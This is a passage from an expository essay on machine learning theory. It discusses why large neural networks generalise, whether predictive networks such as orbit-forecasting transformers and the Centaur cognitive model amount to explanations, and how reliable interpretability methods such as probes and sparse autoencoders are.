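In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tried something like the coin-tossing test on real networks, as Wilson recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). They gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels, but networks of the same kind trained on the correct labels did well on new photographs.

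A network that has learned random labels has only memorised them, and it can do no better than guess on new photographs. The experiment therefore showed that these networks could fit almost any labelling, so their fit to the correct labels was not by itself evidence that they had learned to recognise anything. The VC dimension couldn't explain why networks trained on the correct labels did learn to recognise new photographs, since it is the same for both kinds of training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which such enormous models are simple, and repeated this in a new version of the paper five years later.

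They also proposed a test for any explanation of why networks do well on new data. If a measure of how well a network should do gives the same value whether the network was trained on correct labels or random ones, the measure must be wrong, because only networks trained on correct labels do well.

### Double descent

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that adding parameters beyond the point where a model fits its training data perfectly often reduces its error on new data. Textbooks had taught that as a model gets more parameters, this error falls while the model picks up real patterns and then rises as it starts to fit noise. With still more parameters, the error can fall a second time, a pattern called double descent, which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then studied in deep networks. Wilson traces it back to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989. It also occurs in linear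 models, so it is not specific to neural networks.

A calculation with two bad thermometers shows how an extra parameter can help. Suppose we estimate the temperature as $w$ times the first thermometer's reading, and set $w$ from one day's data. The true temperature that day was 2 degrees and the thermometer read 0.1, so a perfect fit requires $w = 20$. If the thermometer correctly reads 2 the next day, our estimate is 40.

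Adding a second thermometer, which read 3 on the first day, gives two weights but still only one observation, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.022 and 0.666. If both thermometers read 2 the next day, the estimate is 1.4, which is much closer. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero finds the same pair, because every step changes the weights in proportion to the readings of 0.1 and 3.

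The example is contrived, since the first thermometer read close to zero. But a linear model with just enough parameters to fit noisy data has only one solution, and finding it often involves dividing by a small number. Extra parameters allow other perfect fits, but the estimate improves only if the rule for choosing among them picks a better one. Weights of 20 and 0, for example, still fit perfectly and still give an estimate of 40. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, likewise attributes double descent to well-chosen biases in models with more parameters than they need.

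### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that neither networks' ability to fit random labels nor double descent requires a new theory of learning. He explains both with a soft inductive bias, which allows a model to fit anything but favours simple solutions among those that fit. The traditional remedy for overfitting was to forbid complicated solutions altogether.

His main example is a polynomial with a penalty,

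$$f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j, \qquad \text{penalty} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2$$

where $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so that high powers cost more than low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest good fit is the line, even though the polynomial may have 150 powers available. If the data are pure noise, it can use the high powers and fit the noise exactly. In experiments on three kinds of data and many sample sizes, a polynomial with 15 powers and this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and a polynomial with 15 powers and no penalty. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10 using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that is not a neural network.

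This gives an intuition. A theorem that is decades old makes it precise. Before looking at the data, assign every possible trained model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model's error rate on new data satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is its error rate on the $n$ training examples, which must be independent. The weights needn't express anyone's beliefs, and a poor choice only makes the bound weaker. Wilson uses a choice that gives a model about $2^{-C}$ if it compresses to a file of $C$ bits.

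CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 95% probability its error on new photographs is at most 26 percentage points above its training error. An uncompressed network with a million 32-bit parameters takes up 32 million bits, and the bound on this gap is then far above 100 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the error.

Random labels give a different result. Each label is picked at random from ten, so it takes about 3.3 bits to record, and we can't expect to compress 50,000 of them below about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all must take up at least that much space, because we could recover the labels from it. The bound then exceeds 100%, as it should, since such a network does no better than chance on new photographs. This measure therefore passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

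The reasoning is much the same as in Cover's count. There are few short files, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data well by luck, but there are so many long files that one of them almost certainly will. The unit that fitted twelve flats could produce 134 labellings of them. Specifying one of those labellings takes about seven bits, and the unit accounted for twelve bits of labels.

The bounds can also be informative for real networks. Wilson cites a result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Other researchers have obtained useful bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

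But the theorem begins with a network that has already learned something compressible. It doesn't explain why training finds one. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, and calls the reason an open question. One suggestion is that simple solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights as networks grow, so that almost any way of searching will come across them. In support of this, he cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as ones trained in the usual way. (This would be hopelessly slow for a large network.)

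*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* states that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, which seems to contradict Wilson. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish between checking a trained network and predicting what a training recipe will produce. Wilson is right that older mathematical bounds can certify that a compressible network will generalise, once it has been trained. A theory of training would also have to predict which recipes produce compressible networks, and the bounds don't do that.

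### Sloppy models and the effective number of parameters

Instead of counting parameters, we can measure a model's compressed size or count the combinations of parameters that the data determine. Physicists call a model sloppy if a few combinations largely fix its behaviour and its sensitivity to different combinations varies by many orders of magnitude.

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes in a model's parameters affect its predictions for the data. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how tightly the data constrain that combination.

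Suppose we fit a polynomial with five coefficients, from a constant up to $x^4$, to measurements spread evenly between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. For measurement noise of size 1, the eigenvalues per measurement are about 1.6, 0.21, 0.011, 0.00031 and 0.0000033, so the largest is nearly half a million times the smallest. Changing the coefficients by one unit along the combination with the largest eigenvalue typically moves the curve by 1.25, while the same change along the one with the smallest moves it by about 0.002. We may therefore know the curve very accurately and have almost no idea what the separate coefficients are.

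Wilson uses a related quantity, the effective dimensionality,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and $\alpha$ decides how large one must be to count. A large eigenvalue adds nearly 1 to the total and a tiny one adds nearly 0. If $\alpha$ is 1, the five coefficients count as about 3.2 parameters after 1,000 measurements and about 4.2 after 100,000. The effective number therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

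For a network, Wilson calculates the effective number of parameters from the curvature of the loss, which plays a similar role to the Fisher information. As networks get wider, this number rises until they can fit the training data perfectly. After that point, the number and the error on new data fall together. This fits the account of double descent above, although it describes the second descent more than it explains why it happens.

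Most connection strengths in the simulated lobster circuits of Prinz and colleagues could also vary widely. Asking for the true value of each parameter makes little sense in such systems, and a good fit doesn't depend on finding it.

One reason for caution is that the effective number depends on how we write the parameters down. If we measure distance in metres instead of kilometres, the rent unit makes the same predictions, but the eigenvalue for its distance weight alone becomes a million times larger. Wilson acknowledges a version of this problem and says that flatness, meaning low curvature of the loss, isn't the only thing that affects performance on new data.

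The other, more serious reason is that a combination of parameters may be unimportant where we have data but matter elsewhere. In the polynomial, the change that typically moves the curve by 0.002 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ moves it by about 1.7 at $x = 2$.

### Why physicists still want few parameters

Theories with few parameters have served physicists best in extrapolation. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, define the efficiency of a fit as the number of data divided by the number of parameters, $D/P$, and say that science aims to make it as large as possible. A perfect theory would have no free parameters. Their example is Newton's law of gravitation, which has one constant, $G$. An experimenter can measure $G$ with billiard balls or apples and then use the same value for the Moon.

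The ratio of data points to parameters is a poor measure. Boué's formula has only one parameter, so with 1,000 data points its ratio is 1,000, yet it predicts nothing. Counting bits instead of parameters fixes this. Boué's parameter uses 8,000 bits to reproduce 8,000 bits of data, while the first three digits of $G$ take about ten bits and describe the motion of every planet fairly well. Stated in bits, the physicists' preference agrees with Wilson's bound, and a network with billions of weights can also score well if it can be compressed enough.

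Hansen and Succi partly answer this objection themselves. They note that data with thousands of dimensions often lie in a region with far fewer, perhaps 40, and they consider it remarkable that networks can find such regions. They also accept that machine learning often succeeds with more parameters than data, where overfitting should have made it fail, and they advise scientists to use this even though no systematic theory explains it.

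But the compression bound covers only new data from the same source as the training data, and moving from billiard balls to the Moon is a change of source. Physicists trust that step because $G$ has come out the same in very different experiments. Using a network in new conditions requires the same kind of evidence, which neither the network's size nor how well it fits can provide.

### What held-out data can test

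Most researchers rely on a held-out test set instead of calculating bounds. The theorem shows why this works for a network with any number of parameters. If the network is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out examples, we can give it the whole weight, $P(h) = 1$, which makes the complexity term zero. With 10,000 held-out examples, there is then a 95% probability that the network's true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

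Choosing among networks by their results on the held-out examples weakens the guarantee, but not by much if the candidates are fixed in advance. For the best of 100 networks, the margin rises from 1.2 points to about 2. It can rise much more if people keep designing new networks in response to earlier results.

The result is an average over cases like the ones in the sample, so a rare failure can easily go unnoticed. If a network goes badly wrong in one case in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 held-out examples include no such case. A larger sample helps, but a Popperian would look for the kind of case most likely to make the network fail, as in the search for the tall woman. That requires some idea of what the network might be getting wrong.

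More held-out data of the same kind can't help us choose between two models that agree on every case the source produces. The two settings of the rent unit, (12, −20, 300) and (10, 0, 320), give the same rent for any flat whose area in square metres is ten times its distance in kilometres, plus ten. Suppose that every flat in some city follows this rule, with bigger flats further out. Both settings would then have the same error even on ten million held-out flats, although distance lowers the rent in one and has no effect in the other. A small flat far from the centre could decide between them, but the city has none, so someone would have to build one.

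## Does accurate prediction amount to explanation?

A city might have no small flats far from its centre. If one person could say what such a flat would rent for, and another could predict only the rents of existing flats, we would normally say that the first person understood the city's rents better.

People who argue about whether neural networks explain anything often mean different things by "explain". The mid-twentieth-century philosopher Carl Hempel thought that scientists explain an event by deriving it from laws, as astronomers derive an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. This account is too broad. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the Sun, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that high. Other philosophers say that explaining an event means identifying its causes. A falling barometer predicts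 storms well but doesn't explain them, because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands barometers knows that pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Researchers can test a model for this kind of understanding by making a change that the training data never included, then comparing the model's answer with what actually happens. The test doesn't require anyone to be able to read the model, so it isn't biased against large networks. Linehan ought to accept it, because one of his reasons for counting language models as theories is that people can ask them what would happen if things were different. Passing might not satisfy someone who wants a derivation from laws, but a network that failed would be hard to defend as an explanation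 in any of these senses.

### Orbits without gravity

We can use Kepler's ellipses to predict where a planet will be next year. With Newton's law of gravitation, we can also work out what would happen if the Sun's mass doubled overnight. The Earth would move into an ellipse that brought it, at its closest, to a third of its present distance from the Sun, and a year would last about 141 days. We couldn't work this out from the shape of the Earth's present orbit.

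Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also acquire Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position. Planets don't move far in one step, so repeating the last position would already account for about 99.8% of the variation around each orbit's average. But the network's squared error was some 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller when it forecast 100 steps ahead.

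They then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and considered only the strength of the force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network the true force at two moments in each test system. The masses stay the same, so the force at every other moment follows from the distance. If the force is 36 units at one distance, it is 9 at twice that distance and 4 at three times that distance.

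To find out what rule the network's answers followed, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit them. Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance. From five samples of the network's answers, the program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five left out the distance altogether. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the output of a very simple method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and used the two most similar known cases to estimate the force. The search recovered Newton's law all five times.

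Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. Because of the control, the result is good evidence that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they followed five other laws. A search like this always returns some formula, and if no simple formula fits the answers well, the one it returns may depend on which points happened to be in the sample.

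Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without learning the law. Networks trained on records of games predicted a legal next move over 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one. The network had needed to distinguish between boards only when their legal moves differed. Similarly, a network can continue an ellipse without using any information about forces.

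### A different recipe for orbits

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network received.

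The number of past positions matters because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t(\Delta t)^2$$

where $r_t$ is its present position, $r_{t-1}$ the one before, and $a_t$ the acceleration that gravity gives it. The first two terms continue its present motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the star. Two positions are enough to make the prediction, provided that the network can work out the acceleration.

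When the network received only two positions, Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly from a weighted sum of its activations. The fit was 0.999, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. With 100 positions, the fit was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network that received 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, even though the Newtonian force was harder to read from its activations.

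This shows that a fairly small change to the training recipe can affect whether a network represents force, but not that the network could predict the effect of a change missing from its training data. Every star in Liu's data had the same mass, so the network never had to represent the effect of a heavier one.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did change the star's mass. They kept the bins, trained networks by nine recipes, and fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit. To score the direction of the predicted force, they used the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ordinary recipe averaged 0.337. The best one, which used positions relative to the star and an extra objective about how activations change from one moment to the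 next, averaged 0.544. (A constant error of 57 degrees would give the same score.)

When Christou and colleagues doubled the star's mass without retraining, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413. Gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star however heavy the star is, so a network that had learned even this should have handled the change. They ran each recipe only once, so the ranking of the recipes is uncertain, but none of the scores was close to 1.

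One change also made their forecasts more accurate but less consistent with a physical law. Adding a component that represents the distances and relative motion between bodies reduced the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063, the lowest of the versions they compared. But the planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than it had without that component.

### Centaur: predicting choices and making them

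Psychologists have no equivalent of Newton's laws for checking a network's answers about human decisions, but they do have many small cognitive models. One of the oldest, the Rescorla–Wagner model, assumes that people keep a running estimate of how good each option is and move it part of the way towards each new result. Suppose that the estimates for two options both start at 0.5 and move halfway each time. If the first option gives a reward of 1, its estimate rises to 0.75. A second formula turns the estimates into choice probabilities, and at a typical setting it gives the first option a 65% chance of being chosen next. The model has about three parameters in total.

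In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on records of people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They called the result Centaur. A critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, but argues that it does not provide a theory.

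Predicting a person's next choice can be much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a participant chooses between two buttons 100 times. The left button usually pays until the fiftieth trial, when the experimenter secretly swaps the payoffs. The participant presses left until five trials after the swap, then presses right for the rest of the game. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But if we use the rule to generate those choices, starting from the participant's first press, it chooses left every time, even after the swap.

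In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur both ways. To measure prediction, they gave it a participant's actual choices up to each point and had it predict the next one. Then they had it play alone, with only its own choices and their results as history. The second test is close to a test of an unobserved change, because a psychologist who wants to know how people would behave in a new experiment has no record of their choices to supply.

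In a task with a swap at the halfway point, Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama. Playing alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed buttons at all. Llama, the worse predictor, adapted more realistically. (The choices to predict in this task came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not from people, so the comparison with human behaviour is indirect.)

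A second task did use human data. People choose between two options either once or six times, and they explore the less familiar option more when they have six choices, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model. But when it played alone, it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. Binz and colleagues had used both types of task in training. In a card-sorting task that was new to Centaur, a specialised model did better at both prediction and simulation.

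Centaur has had some success when playing alone. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a result from Binz and colleagues' paper on a two-stage task, in which a person's first choice usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to another. Some people plan, considering whether a reward followed the usual route or the unusual one, while others just repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduced the human mixture of planners, repeaters and people in between. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning. The lack of one matters if explanation means identifying causes, but not to someone who cares only whether Centaur gives the right answers under changed conditions. For that person, Centaur's failures in the other tasks are more serious.

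*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and that it would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. Like Chomsky's remark that anything goes, this criticism applies better to the training method than to the trained Centaur, because Namazova and colleagues showed that some of the trained model's behaviour is wrong.

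If Linehan is right that some subjects need enormous theories, human choice is plausibly one of them. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as readable program code, matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand. In the experiments where this holds, a model can predict well and still be readable.

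Binz and colleagues also present Centaur as a guide for developing cognitive theories, a more modest use that doesn't require Centaur to be a theory itself.

### Networks as models of the brain

Researchers have argued for longer about whether networks explain vision. In 2012 a network called AlexNet cut the error rate in a well-known contest for recognising objects in photographs from 25.8% to 16.4%, and later networks got it below 1%. Because people also recognise objects well, and neuroscience partly inspired the design of networks, some researchers proposed the networks as models of human vision.

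Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, say that a good model should both predict behaviour and help us understand it. They call networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects. They also want prediction to meet a stricter standard than overall accuracy. If a person and a network each get 90 out of 100 photographs right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 81 and both wrong on about one. Their results will therefore match on about 82 photographs even if they see in different ways. Checking whether they make mistakes on the same photographs is more informative.

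Wichmann and Geirhos prefer simple models, and quote the statistician George Box's remark that overparameterisation is often a mark of mediocrity. But they accept that perhaps no simple model can predict behaviour as complicated as object recognition. They conclude that the choice of model depends on its purpose, so a network that is excellent for prediction can be poor for explanation.

Jeffrey Bowers and others have been more critical. A network may match people on ordinary photographs because it relies on a different feature that usually accompanies the one people use. For example, if people recognize cats by their shape and a network recognizes them by their fur, they will agree about nearly every photograph of a cat but disagree about a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues had made pictures like this and found that the standard networks of the time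 mostly went by the skin, whereas people went by the outline.

*Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentaries on an earlier article, therefore argues that psychological experiments that change one thing at a time should have a central role in building models of vision. Some opponents, who run public benchmarks that compare networks with brains and behaviour, complained that Bowers and his colleagues offered no better model and wanted a separate one for each phenomenon. A model doesn't become an explanation because nobody has a better one, though it is reasonable to ask critics for an alternative. The benchmarks' supporters were also adding new comparisons, which could include the kind of experiments Bowers wants.

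In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues applied a similar test to training recipes in a study of grid cells. These neurons, first found in rats, fire when the animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Several groups had trained networks to track their position from their speed and direction of movement, and found units with similar patterns. This suggested that brains have grid cells because the task calls for them. Schaeffer and colleagues trained many networks on the task while varying the architecture and hyperparameters. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on the modellers' choices, such as how they encoded the position that the network had to report. If the task alone explained grid cells, the units should have appeared regardless of these choices.

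### Is opacity the problem?

Sullivan, who compared networks to toy models, thinks people overstate the problem of opacity. In her view, how much we can understand through a model depends mainly on the evidence connecting it to its target. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to skin cancer, so a network that detects cancer from photographs can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Without such evidence, even a readable model wouldn't help much. The orbit experiment supports her in one respect, because Vafa and colleagues didn't need to interpret any of their network's weights to discover that its answers didn't follow Newton's law.

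Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network only to find ideas, which they then justify by other means. His example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic property called its signature, but they didn't know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78% of the time, when chance would have given about 25%. They then measured which geometric quantities most affected its predictions, and the top three led them to a conjecture. The conjecture turned out to be false, but they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't mention the network, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the network made its predictions.

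Duede thinks opacity is a real obstacle when the network's output is itself the scientific claim, as in protein structure prediction. He accepts that success on held-out examples gives some support, but says it is less than most disciplines require. That standard seems too strict for AlphaFold 2's predictions about natural proteins, which have passed a hard blind test, since a biologist can trust a well-tested instrument without knowing how it works. His worry is more convincing for mutated or designed proteins, because success with natural proteins may not carry over to them and nobody can check the predictions by inspecting how the network reached them. Results for these proteins have been mixed.

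Contrary to Duede, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* counts AlphaFold's opaque output as knowledge that scientists can have collectively. But this is knowledge of a protein's shape. A community could know the shapes of millions of proteins and still be unable to say why any of them folds as it does, or how a change to its sequence would affect it.

### Particular networks and the general view

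People who regard trained networks as theories can attribute many of these failures to the particular networks tested. Vafa's force predictions came from one architecture and one way of encoding positions, and Liu's changes to the setup produced a network that represents force well. Centaur's trouble with the swapped buttons can't be a general defect of language models, since the Llama model it came from did better. A future network might pass all of these tests.

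A stronger objection to the view is that test error can favour the wrong model. Anyone choosing between Liu's two networks by forecast accuracy would have rejected the one that represented force more precisely. More orbits of the same kind might not have changed that choice, because fitting an ellipse is a good way to predict an orbit. The problem affects networks of any architecture when the only evidence for them is their accuracy on data from the same source as their training data.

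A supporter can answer that the network that fits ellipses is a theory of orbits and was never meant to be a theory of gravity. This is consistent, and Kepler's laws were a theory too. But by the same reasoning, Centaur is at most a theory of what people choose next, given their earlier choices, in experiments like those it was trained on. To claim more for a network, its supporters would have to show that it correctly predicts the effects of a change specified in advance, such as a heavier star or a swapped pair of buttons.

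## Can an account of what happens inside a network be shown wrong?

Liu and colleagues said that one of their orbit networks represented force. This is a claim about the network's activations, and it could be false even if all the network's forecasts were right. Their evidence was that a weighted sum of the activations gave the force almost exactly. Researchers have several methods for supporting claims of this kind, but some have given equally convincing results for networks that had learned nothing.

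### Probes and arbitrary labels

Liu's weighted sum is a linear probe, a single unit like the one that estimated rents, except that its inputs are the activations in one layer of a network. To build a probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs a language model on several thousand sentences, saves the activations at each noun, labels the nouns singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the labels. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The probe's accuracy measures how well a simple calculation can extract the information from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

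The probe's accuracy has to be measured on sentences it wasn't trained on, because by Cover's formula a probe with 4,097 weights can reproduce practically any labelling of 5,000 points in general position.

Even success on new sentences may be due to the probe more than the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be type 7 in every sentence and "run" type 12. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, but it will then be right about the same words in new sentences. They defined a probe's selectivity as

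$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe's selectivity is low, we can't tell whether its success is due to the structure we were looking for. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

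Some probes do very well on the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports one that got 74% of them right, compared with about 94% of the real parts of speech. But other experiments in the paper suggested that this probe was unusually selective, so the paper questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. The objection has some merit, because a network's activations usually do contain the identity of the current word, which is all the random labels depend on. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length instead, the number of bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise a long list then scores badly, much as an incompressible network does in Wilson's bound.

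The right control for a probe depends on what shortcut the probe could use to score well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Each probe was therefore compared with a control trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

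Probes can pass such tests clearly. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes trained on labels from the wrong sequences stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. This is excellent evidence that the networks contained information about parity, but it doesn't show that they used it. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting the direction the probe reads and seeing whether the network gets worse doesn't test whether the network needs the information. The network may also store it along other directions, where a new probe trained after the deletion could still find it.

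### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation vector (the list of all the activations in a layer) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two parts. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises

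$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which can't be negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second penalises using many features. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two units, and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector is (3, 4), and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 rebuild the vector perfectly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Strengths of 0, 0 and 5 also rebuild it perfectly, with a penalty of only 0.5, so training favors using the third feature alone. Lowering its strength to 4.95 reduces the total of error and penalty slightly further, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. All three directions have length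 1. Without a limit on length, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

Researchers give the dictionary more features than the layer has units because they suspect that networks also store more features than they have units. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, a network stores features in overlapping directions and uses only a few at once.

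But the simplest description may not match what the network does. Suppose the two units carry two separate facts, which always occur together in the data in the proportions 3 to 4. The autoencoder would represent them as a single feature and rebuild every vector almost perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, no method based only on rebuilding activations can reliably separate features that always occur together.

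After training the autoencoder, researchers still have to describe what each feature stands for. They read the passages in which the feature is strongest and write a description, or have a language model do this. They can then score the description by how well a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active.

### Randomised networks

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if we replace the network's weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this test for saliency maps, an older method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. For the rent unit, the equivalent of a saliency map is the pair of weights, 12 and −20, which determine how much the estimate depends on area and distance. If we changed the weights to 3 and 7, the explanation would have to change too.

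*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, whose attribution maps turned out not to depend on the network's weights or its training data. A map that mainly traces the outlines of objects in the picture will look sensible whatever network it is supposed to explain.

Other kinds of map passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) ranked the parts of each picture by importance before and after the randomisation. For a method called integrated gradients, the correlation between the two rankings dropped close to zero as soon as the last layer was random. The failures are also open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. It used pictures designed to contain several objects, only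 one of which determined the right answer. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions with random weights. In some of these, the weights in each part of the network had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They trained autoencoders on every version and took 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether words marked in passages had really activated the feature.

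The random networks' features got scores surprisingly similar to those of the trained networks, and in the largest model the results overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each word, and those scores were near chance. So the scoring method works, but a high score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

A random network can score well because it still responds differently to different words. If one of its features is active only on the word "Tuesday", a language model can describe that feature perfectly, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. This difference is evidence that some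 features of trained networks reflect learning, but the usual scores don't show it. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network activations and changed only the random seed. When they used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable across seeds than TopK, a newer design that has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

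This is strong evidence against the claim that an autoencoder lists the features the network really uses, since two such lists should mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations. Its features could then be worth having if they help with something, even if training with another seed gives different ones.

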